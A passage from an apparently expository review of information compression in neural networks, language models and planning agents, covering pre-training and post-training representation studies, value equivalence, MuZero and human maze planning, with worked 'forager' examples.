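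If the encoder represents a brown mushroom by a bell curve centred on 1 and a red one by a bell curve centred on −1, both with variance 1, the penalty is 0.72 bits, although T carries only 0.49 bits about colour. Because the penalty exceeds the information the network stores, the method can discard more than the exact bottleneck would.

Since the noise is part of the network, I(X;T) is finite and each bit can be penalised, as the original theory assumes. The trade-off parameter can still be hard to use when each image has exactly one correct label, as Kolchinsky and colleagues found. A limit on I(X;T) also does not stop an encoder from memorising its training examples. Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 216 small networks with their estimate of I(X;T) held at about half its usual level, and the networks still differed in how well they generalised. The best predictor of those differences combined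 the information in the representation with the encoder's dependence on its training data, but this predictor had a correlation of only 0.41 with the generalisation gap.

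## What do large language models keep and discard?

During pre-training, the first stage of learning, a large language model reads tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. This stage normally includes no explicit penalty for retaining information, and the experiments on small image classifiers gave conflicting results about whether networks compress without one. Two studies of much larger models also appear to conflict. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues argue in *Learning is Forgetting* that language models learn by retaining only the information relevant to their objectives. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, found that models answering a yes-or-no question about a picture still contained many details unrelated to the question.

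### Measuring information in a large model

For each token it reads, a model computes an internal state at every layer. The state is a list of thousands of numbers, so we can picture it as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Sorting every number into bins, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did, takes too much memory at this scale. Conklin and colleagues used a coarser estimator that considers only where the arrow points:

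1. Scale every state to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
2. Draw 100 reference directions at random.
3. Divide each state among the reference directions, giving larger shares to those closest to its own.
4. Average the shares over all tokens in a sample of text, and calculate the entropy of the result.
5. Do the same for tokens with a common label, such as every occurrence of "mushroom". The average drop in entropy estimates how much information the states carry about the label.

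They divided the results by the largest possible entropy (log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits) and averaged over layers to get a number between 0 and 1.

Conklin and colleagues used the last one to four tokens as the label for X and the same number of following tokens as the label for Y. The ideal labels would be all the text so far and all the text that follows, but most long passages occur only once, so there is nothing to average. They included tokens beyond the next one in Y because later predictions also draw on the current state, so training adjusts that state to help with those predictions too.

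Their score for a model is I(T;Y)/I(X;T), the number of bits about what follows for each bit about what came before.

### Expansion and compression in pre-training

Conklin and colleagues used 10,000 samples of web text to measure released copies of OLMo2, a family of open models, saved throughout training. In the model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), information about both X and Y rose at first. As the prediction error levelled off, information about X began to fall and the score rose. The 32-billion-parameter model followed the same path. In the 1-billion-parameter model, information about both also rose at first but then wavered, and the score slowly got worse.

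Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters did compress, but it was trained on less than a tenth as much text as the small OLMo2 model. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model was still expanding late in training, which they attribute to too little training. Both explanations are plausible, but they proposed them after seeing the results.

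The information that the 7-billion-parameter model lost depended on sequence length. With single tokens, information about the current token fell while information about the next one held steady, as the bottleneck theory predicts. With three or four tokens, information about both fell.

A different measure also shows expansion followed by compression. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, calculated the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which a model's states vary. Two directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 2, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 1.06. After a brief initial collapse, the effective rank rose and then fell in OLMo2 and Pythia, even in models with fewer than a billion parameters. The failure of small models to compress may therefore depend on the measure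 used.

A model can retain information in its minor directions even when its effective rank falls. Li, Agrawal and colleagues tested this with SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model scored 97.0% with all its directions, 96.6% without the ten of greatest variance, and 15.5% with only those ten. Most of what the model needed for the test was in the lower-variance directions, to which a summary of the variance would give little weight.

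### What the score can show

Conklin and colleagues describe a model as optimally compressed when its score approaches 1, where I(T;Y) equals I(X;T), the upper limit set by the data-processing inequality. They acknowledge that this limit is generally looser than the true bottleneck curve. In the mushroom world, a forager who remembers colour perfectly scores 0.53, and one who misremembers it 30% of the time scores 0.63. The second memory holds less information, but both are exactly optimal for their values of β. A model can therefore raise its score by moving along the true curve to a lower rate, without getting closer to the curve. Nobody knows where that curve lies for a full-sized language model, because finding the best encoder would mean solving the same problem the model was trained on.

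Using short sequences also means that the score can exceed its limit of 1. The limit holds only if T depends on Y through X alone, but a model's state depends on all the preceding text, not just the last few tokens. A state that stored only the word before last could help to predict the next word while containing little information about the current one, so its score could exceed 1. Some estimates for four-token sequences did exceed 1, although Conklin and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. The score is more useful for comparing models on the same text than for judging how close any of them is to perfection.

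Across 47 models from six families, the single-token score had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. Information about the current token had a correlation of −0.38 with performance, and information about the next token had almost none (0.08). In better models, then, less of the representation tended to be about the current token. However, models in the same family share much of their design and training data, so the 47 models are not independent cases.

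Information about human preferences was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76. Conklin and colleagues measured this using pairs of answers to the same prompt, estimating how much a model's states revealed about which answer raters had preferred. The preferred answers were often also more relevant or correct, so a model that distinguishes good answers from bad ones would do well on both this measure and the benchmarks, whether or not it represents preferences as such.

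### What survives when a model answers a question

Fedzechkina and colleagues studied three models that accept both pictures and text. They used ordinary photographs and computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects that differed in shape, colour, size and material. They always asked whether a certain object was in the picture, and the model had to answer in one word. They also added noise to some of the pictures, which often changed the answer from yes to no.

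The answer carries at most one bit. Probes were used to test what other information was available when the model produced it. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact about the picture from a set of numbers inside the model. Some probes use the internal state, and others use the output scores, or logits, which the model computes for every token in its vocabulary and converts into probabilities. The table gives probe accuracy for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the computer-generated scenes.

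| What the probe reads | Type of noise | Colour of the object asked about | Size of that object | Four attributes of the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state, at the best layer | 100% | 85% | 89% | 65–87% |
| Two output scores ("Yes" and "No") | 37% | 14% | 56% | 50% |
| 30 to 40 output scores | 90% | 84% | 73% | 50–57% |
| 15 times as many output scores | 100% | 85% | 87% | 50–75% |
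| *Guessing* | *33%* | *12%* | *50%* | *50%* |

Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the models' internal state contained information about every attribute they tested, including attributes of objects that no question mentioned. They describe these results as near the ceiling, which fits some attributes, but accuracy for the unmentioned objects was as low as 56% in one model. In the photographs, probes detected with at least 93% accuracy whether a person was present, even when the question was about something else.

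The two scores that decide the answer contained much less. They accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the amount of noise, which did affect the answer, and revealed nothing about the other objects. Longer lists of scores revealed more. The scores for other words hardly affect a yes-or-no answer, but the model computes them from the same internal state, so they can carry unused details. Many commercial services show users the top 20 scores, and from those alone a probe could still identify the object's colour 48% of the time.

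There was some sign of selection. Probes on the output scores recovered an attribute more accurately if the question had mentioned it. Even with the longest list, the probes' accuracy was at or near chance for two of the four attributes of the other objects, although the internal state contained some information about those attributes.

### How far the two studies conflict

Language models discard nothing in the sense of making details impossible to recover, so the studies' findings about compression need not conflict. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same final internal state. The state is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so two prompts produce the same state either for all parameter values or only for a vanishingly small set of them. For any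 two prompts, some parameter values clearly produce different states, so only the second case is possible. Random starting weights almost certainly fall outside that set, and training doesn't move them into it. The researchers found no identical states in billions of comparisons across six models. Given the states at every position in a layer, they could also reconstruct the exact prompt by trying possible tokens one position at a time.

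If we could measure the states with perfect precision, I(X;T) would therefore equal the full entropy of the prompt throughout training. As with the tanh networks, compression appears only at a limited resolution, and the one in *Learning is Forgetting* is very coarse. For single tokens, the highest I(X;T) in any fully trained model was 0.15, or about 1 bit out of a possible 6.64. Identifying a token takes far more than one bit, yet *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes can identify tokens with high accuracy in the earliest layers. The probes' accuracy then falls, partly recovers and falls again near the output. The estimator evidently misses most of the information a probe can find.

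Suppose a mushroom's colour moves a state 10 units east or west, and its size moves the state 1 unit north or south. Sorting the states by the nearest of the four main compass points records the colour but loses the size, although a probe can still read the size without error. A model that stretched its states further along the east–west line during training would appear to compress, even though both features were still readable.

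The two groups also took their measurements in different places, so a model could do well on both measures. Conklin and colleagues averaged over all layers and all positions in ordinary text, while Fedzechkina and colleagues used the most informative layer, and only at the position where the answer begins.

The probes also do not show that the models used the information they contained. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a high decoding score shows that information is available, not how much it shapes the representation. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from small networks that process nested brackets. Probes could recover three variables from the networks: nesting depth, the distance between brackets, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the parts of the state that encoded depth and distance had almost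 no effect on performance, but blocking the network's access to the bracket that had to close next ruined it.

Unused information persists partly because of how these models are built. Most have residual connections, so each layer adds its output to the existing state instead of replacing it. A detail that enters at an early layer therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Cancelling it uses some of the network's capacity, and pre-training rewards doing so only if the detail interferes with prediction.

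The results are therefore compatible, because pre-training can organize a model's states more around predictive information overall while leaving much other detail readable. The evidence does not show that models retain *only* what is relevant to their objectives.

### The target of a general-purpose model

The answer also depends on what counts as relevant. The information bottleneck needs a target variable, but Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has to support many targets that nobody specified in advance, such as captions, answers and follow-up questions. They leave open what such a model's target is.

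The next token alone is too narrow a description of what a language model keeps information about. Suppose the next mushroom is equally likely to be brown in two woods, but the way home is different. A forager who had to predict only the next mushroom could forget which wood she was in, but she would need to remember it to predict the rest of the journey. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences produced by processes with hidden states. The networks represented the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far. These probabilities are a sufficient statistic for the whole future of the sequence, and they contained more information than the networks needed to predict the next token.

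For a language model, the future includes any question that a user might ask, but some details still take priority. Suppose the forager sees a mushroom and must later answer one question about it. The question is about the mushroom's colour 90% of the time, its size 9% of the time and its side of the path 1% of the time. Remembering each feature takes 1 bit, which is relevant only if the question is about that feature, so the bit for colour provides 0.9 bits of relevant information on average. The bottleneck stores colour once β passes 1/0.9, or 1.11, size once β passes 11.1, and side once β passes 100. With β above 100, the forager should remember all three, even though each answer needs only one.

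This explains why a model might extract so many details from a picture before processing the question. It does not fully explain the probe results, because the model has already processed the question by the time it begins the answer. If a later question concerns something else, the model can still use the states it computed for the picture. The extra details at the answer position are more likely to be left over from earlier processing than to be needed for the current answer.

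### What post-training changes

After pre-training a model, developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, they train it to favour the better of two answers, and in reinforcement learning they reward it, for instance for correct solutions. These stages have narrower objectives than predicting all text, so one might expect the model to discard information that is irrelevant to them.

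Conklin and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. In the Llama family, post-trained models consistently contained more information about preferences, while I(X;T) hardly changed. In the Gemma family, this was clear only for Gemma 3, the latest version. Conklin and colleagues suggest that pre-training produces the broad compression and post-training changes what information the compressed states contain. But their estimator uses only the overall directions of the states, so it cannot distinguish new information about preferences from old information that has become more prominent.

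Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that the effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, then fell during reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. Its answers had evidently become less varied, but we can't infer from this whether it had lost any information.

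In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things that can happen to information that post-training does not reward. The model may erase it, keep it but stop using it in decisions, or keep using it while giving it a smaller share of the variance. To tell these apart, they trained small transformers on artificial sequences with two hidden variables, then rewarded decisions that depended on only one of them.

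After supervised fine-tuning, probes recovered the part of the unrewarded variable that helps to predict the next token 98% as well as before. The variable's influence on decisions had fallen to 15% of its original level. In one form of reinforcement learning, the networks earned the same reward and the variable kept all its influence. The difference came from an anchor, a penalty for departing from the original model. With an anchor, the best policy is

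π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a)),

which is the policy compression formula with the original model, π₀, in place of the overall frequencies P(a). If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential multiplies both by the same amount. A model that originally preferred one to the other by three to one therefore still does, and whatever information that preference depended on still matters. Li, Zheng and colleagues note that most current recipes for reinforcement learning leave the anchor out.

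In these experiments, near-complete erasure occurred only when very long training was combined with strong pressure to shrink the weights, and only for information that was not needed to earn the reward or predict the next token. In three pairs of released Qwen models, post-training reduced the effective rank of the later layers by 12–19%, but probes recovered the hidden states of artificial sequences almost as well as before. Information can still become harder to use when it accounts for less of the variance. In the small networks, a new classifier took longer to learn to read the unrewarded variable when that variable retained less variance.

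Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar gap between what models represent and what they use, in six language models tested on natural text. One test asked whether negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France", were true. Laubrock measured how well answers separated true statements from false ones on a scale where 0 is chance, 4.54 is the maximum, and negative values mean the answers tend to be reversed. Before post-training, probes reached the maximum in every model, but the answers of OLMo 2 scored only 0.80 and those of Apertus scored −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning raised these scores to 3.36 and 4.54.

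Fine-tuning had mostly taught these models to use information they already contained. To locate the change, Laubrock copied internal states from the fine-tuned models into the originals. Copying the states that come after the statement, halfway through the network, was enough to correct the answers. But in OLMo 2, copying only the states for the statement itself, a few layers earlier, produced 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had also changed how that model represented the statement.

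Post-training can also make answers worse without removing the information behind them. In Laubrock's tests on German texts, probes distinguished human from AI writing well, but the models' own answers did not. On average, those answers became less accurate after post-training. Laubrock then fine-tuned the original OLMo 2 model on examples that included 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. Its answers scored 2.18 on a separate set of newspaper articles, compared with −0.06 after the same fine-tuning without the labelled texts. On short chat messages, the score fell from 0.04 to −0.58, because the features that mark a news article as AI-written do not mark a chat message in the same way.

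## How can an agent model only what its goals require?

An agent that plans needs predictions only to choose between actions, whereas a language model learns to predict whatever text comes next. The agent's world model, which predicts how its environment changes in response to its actions, can therefore omit anything that makes no difference to the choice. Policy compression limits the information that actions carry about the agent's situation, and the same reasoning applies to the model that the agent plans with.

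### Planning in a Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe such an agent's environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the expected reward r(s,a). The transition probabilities and expected rewards depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy π, v_π(s), is the expected total discounted reward for an agent that starts there and follows π.

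An agent can calculate these values by starting with any guess v and repeatedly applying the Bellman update:

new v(s) = average of [r(s,a) + γv(s′)],

where the average covers the actions that π may choose and the states that may follow. Each update replaces the guess for a state with the immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state. With repetition, the guesses converge to v_π.

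Suppose the forager lives on a three-by-three grid with mushrooms in the top right corner. Entering that corner gives a reward of 1, and the forager then stays there. The four actions are steps up, down, left and right, and walking into a wall leaves the forager in place. The discount factor is 0.9. A screen beside the grid is lit or dark with equal probability at each step, and it has no effect on movement or reward. A full state includes the forager's position and the screen, so there are 18 states. Under the best policy, a square next to the mushrooms has a value of 1 and a square two steps away has a value of 0.9, whatever the screen shows.

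### Value equivalence

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) proposed a standard for when a model is good enough for planning. The standard depends on a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions that assign a number to each state, such as value estimates. Two models are value equivalent for those sets if they give the same Bellman update for every policy and every function in them.

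A model that predicts every move correctly but always represents the screen as dark gives the same Bellman update as the true model for any function that depends only on position. This is because the update depends only on the reward and the next position. The forager can also remove the screen from the model. With the screen, there are 18 states and four actions, so a table of transition probabilities has 18 × 4 × 17 = 1,224 independent entries. Without it, there are nine states and the table has 9 × 4 × 8 = 288.

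Adding policies or functions to the sets shrinks the range of acceptable models, because each addition creates more equations that a model must satisfy. If the sets contain all policies but only position-based functions, a model may assign any probability to the screen being lit after each of the 72 combinations of state and action. Suppose the set of functions also includes one that equals 1 when the screen is lit and 0 when it is dark. The correct update for this function is the reward plus 0.9 × ½, so an acceptable model must predict that the screen will be lit with probability ½ after every action. Only the true model does this and also predicts the moves correctly.

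Grimm and colleagues proved that with S states, A actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, at most S(SA − mk) of the transition probabilities remain free. Policies and functions multiply because each function constrains the model once for each policy. Only A policies, one for each action, are needed to cover all possible policies. With these policies, each further function lowers the limit by 72 in the grid world, and the limit reaches zero at 18 functions. The actual range can shrink faster, as it did here because the moves are certain.

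Grimm and colleagues also compared value-equivalent models with models that fitted the observed transitions as closely as possible. They limited the capacity of both kinds and used each to plan in small tasks, such as moving between four rooms or catching a falling object. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when capacity was tightest. A model fitted to every transition can use up its capacity on details that are irrelevant to planning. But the researchers had to supply the functions, for example by calculating the values of randomly generated policies.

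### Models with correct values and false events

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the standard so that a model has to give each policy in a set the correct final values, v_π, but need not give correct updates for other functions. Even when the set contains every policy, several models usually meet this standard, and planning with any of them gives a policy that is optimal in the real environment.

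Some of these models are wrong about what they represent. In one of the researchers' grid worlds, an acceptable model included diagonal moves that were impossible in the real environment, but the errors cancelled out. Similarly, if a step leads to a square worth 0.8, a model in which it leads with equal probability to squares worth 0.7 and 0.9 gives the same value. A model can therefore serve an agent's goals despite containing errors as well as omissions. The errors bring no advantage here, because the true model gives the same values and supports equally good plans.

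The same work proves that a model can give an irrelevant feature any behaviour, as long as the feature does not affect the value of any policy in the set. The set therefore cannot include policies that respond to the screen. Suppose the forager stands beside the mushrooms and follows a policy of entering the corner when the screen is lit and walking into the wall when it is dark. If the screen is dark now, this policy is worth 0.82, because the screen will soon light up. In the model with the permanently dark screen, the same policy is worth 0. A model used to evaluate this policy must therefore represent the screen, even though the policy is pointless.

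### MuZero

MuZero, a game-playing system, learned a model of this kind before the theory existed. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe the model's three parts. The first turns recent observations into an internal state. The second uses an internal state and a hypothetical action to predict the reward and the next internal state. The third predicts each internal state's value and the best policy there. During training, MuZero compares its predictions over five hypothetical steps with the rewards it received, the returns that followed and the policies its search produced. The internal state need not contain enough information to redraw the board or the video-game screen.

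MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero was not. It also set a record across 57 Atari games. A model that learns to predict only rewards, values and policies can therefore support very strong play.

Grimm and colleagues showed that a simplified version of MuZero's training pushes the model towards correct values only for the agent's current policy, but the guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for every deterministic policy. When they added stored value functions from past policies to the training, MuZero's median score on the Atari games improved slightly.

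*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well MuZero's learned model handles unfamiliar policies. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards accurately over short spans for the agents' own policies, but errors grew over longer spans and were larger for action sequences the agents rarely chose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

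He and colleagues then removed the learned policy that normally guides MuZero's search, so the search initially treated all actions as equally promising. This unguided search with the learned model worked to some extent in the pole task but failed completely in the other two. Guidance evidently keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. The test was demanding because the search looked up to 16, 128 and 32 steps ahead in the three tasks, while training had covered only 10, 10 and 5. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that guided search with the learned model matched search with a perfect model, even with about a hundred times as much search time as in training. MuZero's model thus seems reliable for actions close to those its policy favors and much less reliable for others.

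### Choosing what to learn

Value equivalence defines an acceptable model but does not tell an agent how to find one in an unfamiliar environment, or what to do if even the simplest acceptable model exceeds its capacity. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, address both problems with rate-distortion theory. The source X is now the true environment, about which the agent is uncertain, and the representation T is a simplified environment. The distortion between the two is the largest squared difference between their Bellman updates, over all states and the chosen policies and functions. The agent proceeds as follows:

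1. Start with a probability distribution over possible environments.
2. Before each episode, find the encoder with the lowest rate, I(X;T), that keeps average distortion to D or less.
3. Draw one environment from the current distribution and use the encoder to simplify it.
4. For the whole episode, follow the policy that would be best if the simplified environment were real.
5. Update the distribution in light of what happened, and return to step 2.

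Posterior sampling, an older method, omits the simplification and explores as if every detail of the environment were worth learning. Arumugam and Van Roy give the example of a world of many separate problems, in which the nth problem gives a reward of at most 1/n. Posterior sampling keeps trying to learn all of them, while their agent can ignore those whose rewards are too small to matter.

Suppose the forager starts in the centre of the grid and has 3 bits of uncertainty about which of the other eight squares contains the mushrooms. The screen follows one of 1,024 equally likely flicker rules, which adds 10 bits. The proof for the distortion above requires the set of policies to include those that respond to the screen, so the flicker rule still affects the distortion. But Arumugam and Van Roy also analyse a distortion that compares only the values of actions under the best policy. With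 that distortion and D = 0, the target contains just the 3 bits about the mushrooms, so the forager has no reason to study the screen.

The guarantee concerns regret, the shortfall of an agent's performance from the best achievable. For K episodes of H steps each, with a reward of at most 1 per step, the bound for this second distortion is

expected total regret ≤ √(ΓK R(D)) + 2K(H + 1)√D.

Γ is an upper limit on the ratio between the squared expected regret in an episode and the information that the agent gains about its target. The term with Γ is the regret from learning the target, and it grows only with the square root of K, so its average per episode shrinks. The other term is the regret from simplifying the environment, and its average per episode does not shrink with more episodes. If episodes last 10 steps and D is 0.0001, this regret is at most 0.22 per episode, out of a possible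 reward of 10. In the grid world, D is zero, so only the learning term remains. Cutting the target from 13 bits to 3 more than halves that term if Γ stays the same.

A designer can use this bound to choose an acceptable performance gap and find the simplest model that achieves it. If capacity is fixed at R bits instead, the bound becomes

expected total regret ≤ √(ΓKR) + 2K(H + 1)√D(R),

where D(R) is the lowest distortion that R bits allow. This version describes the best model for a given capacity.

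Both bounds assume that a limit Γ exists, but Arumugam and Van Roy do not prove that it does. They also leave open how to carry out the method in large environments. A deeper practical difficulty is that the agent samples a full environment in step 3 before simplifying it, so it must be able to represent the details it will then ignore. The capacity limit applies to what the agent learns about the world, but not to the representations it uses to decide what to learn.

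### Refining a model during learning

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, asks when an agent should add detail. The method starts with a coarse version of the task, which merges states and actions that have similar consequences. Rosas proves that the error in the agent's value estimates is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

Learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified task, and abstraction error measures how much the simplification distorts the real one. While learning error is larger than abstraction error, further practice on the simplified task is worthwhile. Once learning error falls to the size of the abstraction error, the agent increases β, the weight on distortion, to get a finer version of the task.

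Rosas tested the rule on three standard tasks: moving through four rooms, picking up and dropping off a passenger by taxi, and finding a key to open a door. The table shows how much detail remained when the agent first reached optimal performance. Exact merging combines only state–action pairs that are perfectly equivalent for planning. The percentages for the adaptive method are based on how much information the simplified states and actions carry about the originals.

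| Task | State–action pairs | Kept by exact merging | Kept by adaptive method | States kept | Actions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 1,664 | 95% | 32% | 37% | 86% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33% | 16% | 67% | 24% |
| Key and door | 1,165 | 20% | 13% | 37% | 36% |

The adaptive method keeps less information because it allows errors in value that do not change the best action. The information it discards also suits each task. The four-room agent mostly merges locations, while the taxi agent mostly merges actions, since picking up and dropping off matter only in a few situations.

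Another test used a ring of two to seven computers, in which a failed computer made its neighbours more likely to fail. As the ring grew, the agent needed a smaller fraction of the original information to reach 99% of the best performance. Its simplified states carried the most information about local patterns of failure and the number of failed computers. The results are encouraging, but all the tasks were small enough to list every state, and Rosas leaves learning from sampled experience to future work.

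### How people simplify a maze

People also seem to plan with reduced models. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people choose which parts of a problem to include by maximising

performance of the resulting plan in the real task − number of parts included.

In the mazes, each step had a penalty of 1, and so did each obstacle in the mental model. An obstacle was therefore worth including only if it improved the plan by more than one step.

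In the first experiment, 161 people each navigated 12 mazes with seven obstacles apiece. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers divided the 84 obstacles by whether the theory would probably include them or leave them out, and separately by whether awareness of them was high or low. The association between the two divisions was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

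To test whether people were just remembering whatever lay near their path, the researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best path but still important for choosing it. The obstacles disappeared once a participant began to move, and the 78 participants later had to say which of two locations had contained one. The theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

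Two control groups did tasks that required no planning. One group of 88 people looked at the same patterns for the same lengths of time while doing an unrelated task, and another 80 people followed a trail of markers along an earlier participant's route. The theory still helped explain the planners' memories after the researchers controlled for what these groups remembered. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until people moved a mouse over them, and people were more likely to uncover those the theory included.

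These experiments are good evidence that planning shapes what people represent, but weaker evidence that people find the best simplification. Ho and colleagues calculated the predictions by planning with every possible subset of obstacles, which means 128 plans for seven obstacles, though they did not claim that people do this. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding the best simplification this way takes more work than planning with every obstacle included.

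Chen and colleagues' alternative needs no such search. In their model, a person imagines moving along a path, looks a little way ahead, and adds an obstacle to the mental model only when the path is about to run into it. Obstacles that have not mattered for a while may drop out of memory. Chen and colleagues reanalysed Ho and colleagues' data and highlighted three experiments. In the one that tested memory of obstacles, their model had a correlation of 0.95 with people's answers, against 0.93 for the earlier theory, so the two were hard to tell apart. The other two measured which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse, and there the new model's correlations were 0.88 and 0.95, against 0.65 and 0.74 for the earlier theory.

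In 40 randomly generated mazes, the just-in-time model also stored fewer obstacles on average than the theory that optimises the whole set. A planner can thus end up with a goal-relative model without calculating what would be best to leave out. However, the just-in-time model assumes the person can look at the scene again whenever the imagined path changes.

### When the reward changes

A model tailored to one goal can fail when the goal changes. Suppose that entering the mushroom corner still gives a reward of 1 when the screen is lit, but now gives −1 when it is dark. A forager beside the corner whose model includes the screen should enter if the screen is lit and wait if it is dark. Averaged over the two cases, this policy is worth 0.91. A forager whose model contains only positions can learn that entering now gives an average reward of 0, but it cannot plan to wait for the light, however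 much planning it does, because its model leaves out the screen.

Some changes of reward do less damage. If the mushrooms moved to another corner, the model of positions would still be correct, and the forager would only have to learn the new location. Even this change might be harder for a system like MuZero, because it learned its internal states by predicting the old rewards and values. The experiments by He et al. are only indirect evidence of this, since they changed the policy but not the reward.

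One reply is that agents can relearn. The forager's eyes may still register the screen even though its model ignores it, and a run of unexpected losses would give it reason to look for a cause. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) illustrates the benefit of continued learning when an agent's policy changes. Late in training, a world model that kept learning was right in 88–93% of the comparisons between actions where it predicted the largest differences, compared with 53–64% for a model that had stopped learning. But relearning takes time and new experience, and the agent may make serious mistakes in the meantime. Old experience helps only if the agent stored its original observations, because compressed records would lack the screen too.

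Agents can also learn about their environment before they know what will be rewarded. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments on latent learning, in which rats that had explored a maze without a reward quickly found efficient routes once food appeared. The rats had evidently learned more than their earlier behaviour showed. The survey also describes VISR, an artificial system that learns features of its environment and a range of skills without access to the reward for the later task. After brief experience of that reward, VISR estimates how much each feature contributes to it. This works only if the features cover what the reward depends on. If none of them reflects the screen, for example, no set of weights can represent a reward that depends on it.

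The remaining option is to train the model for a wider set of value functions from the start. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) notes that different world models can give identical values for one goal, but proposes that an agent trained on a rich enough set of goals implicitly learns a single model of the environment's dynamics. That model is as accurate as the agent's values. It is also less compressed. Arumugam and Van Roy prove that adding policies or value functions can never lower the rate needed for a given distortion. To prepare for rewards that depend on the screen, the forager must use some of its capacity to represent the screen while the screen still has no effect on reward.

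## What must a capable agent know about its world?

A forager with a single goal can plan well even if its model leaves out the screen beside the grid, but an agent that can pursue many goals can leave out less. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, anyone who can set it goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment behaves. The agent's policy must therefore contain the information in an accurate world model, even if its designers never gave it one.

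In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which supposedly shows that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues argue that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed mapping from states to actions as a model, but the mapping could assign the same action to every state. If going up were the best move everywhere, a forager that always went up would count as a model of its environment, although its behaviour would not reveal where any move leads.

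### Goal depth and failure rate

The newer theorem applies to a Markov decision process with finitely many states and no fixed reward. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. To fit these conditions, suppose the forager can now leave the mushroom corner. Suppose also that one square is muddy, so that a step up from it succeeds with probability P and otherwise leaves the forager in place.

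A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain square or taking a certain action. Each subgoal has to happen now, at the next step or eventually. The goal depth n is the number of subgoals. For example, "step up from the muddy square at some point, and be on the square above one step later" has a depth of 2. Goals can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine itself or find an engineer. The depth of such a goal is that of its longest alternative.

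The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. For every goal of depth n or less,

agent's probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × highest achievable probability.

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The proof also assumes that the agent's choices are not random, but assumes nothing about the agent's design or training.

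### How choices reveal a probability

An observer can find P for the muddy square as follows:

1. Choose a number of attempts, N, and a threshold, k.
2. Give the forager an either-or goal. It can first step left and then succeed in at most k of N attempts to step up from the muddy square, or first step right and then succeed in more than k of them.
3. Watch the first step, which shows which alternative the forager has chosen.
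4. Repeat with every k from 0 to N, and find the lowest k at which the forager steps left.
5. Divide this k by N to estimate P.

The forager can always get back to the muddy square, and it cannot change its chance of success once there, so only its first decision matters. The right choice depends on P. Suppose P is 0.3 and N is 10. The probability of at most 2 successes is 38%, and of at most 3 is 65%. An optimal forager therefore steps right when k is 2 and left when k is 3, so the observer's estimate is 3/10.

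A less reliable forager may switch in the wrong place. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose either alternative as long as the worse one is at least half as likely as the better one. This holds when k is 2 or 3, but not when k is 1 or 4, where the probabilities are 15% and 85%. So it must switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate is between 0.2 and 0.4.

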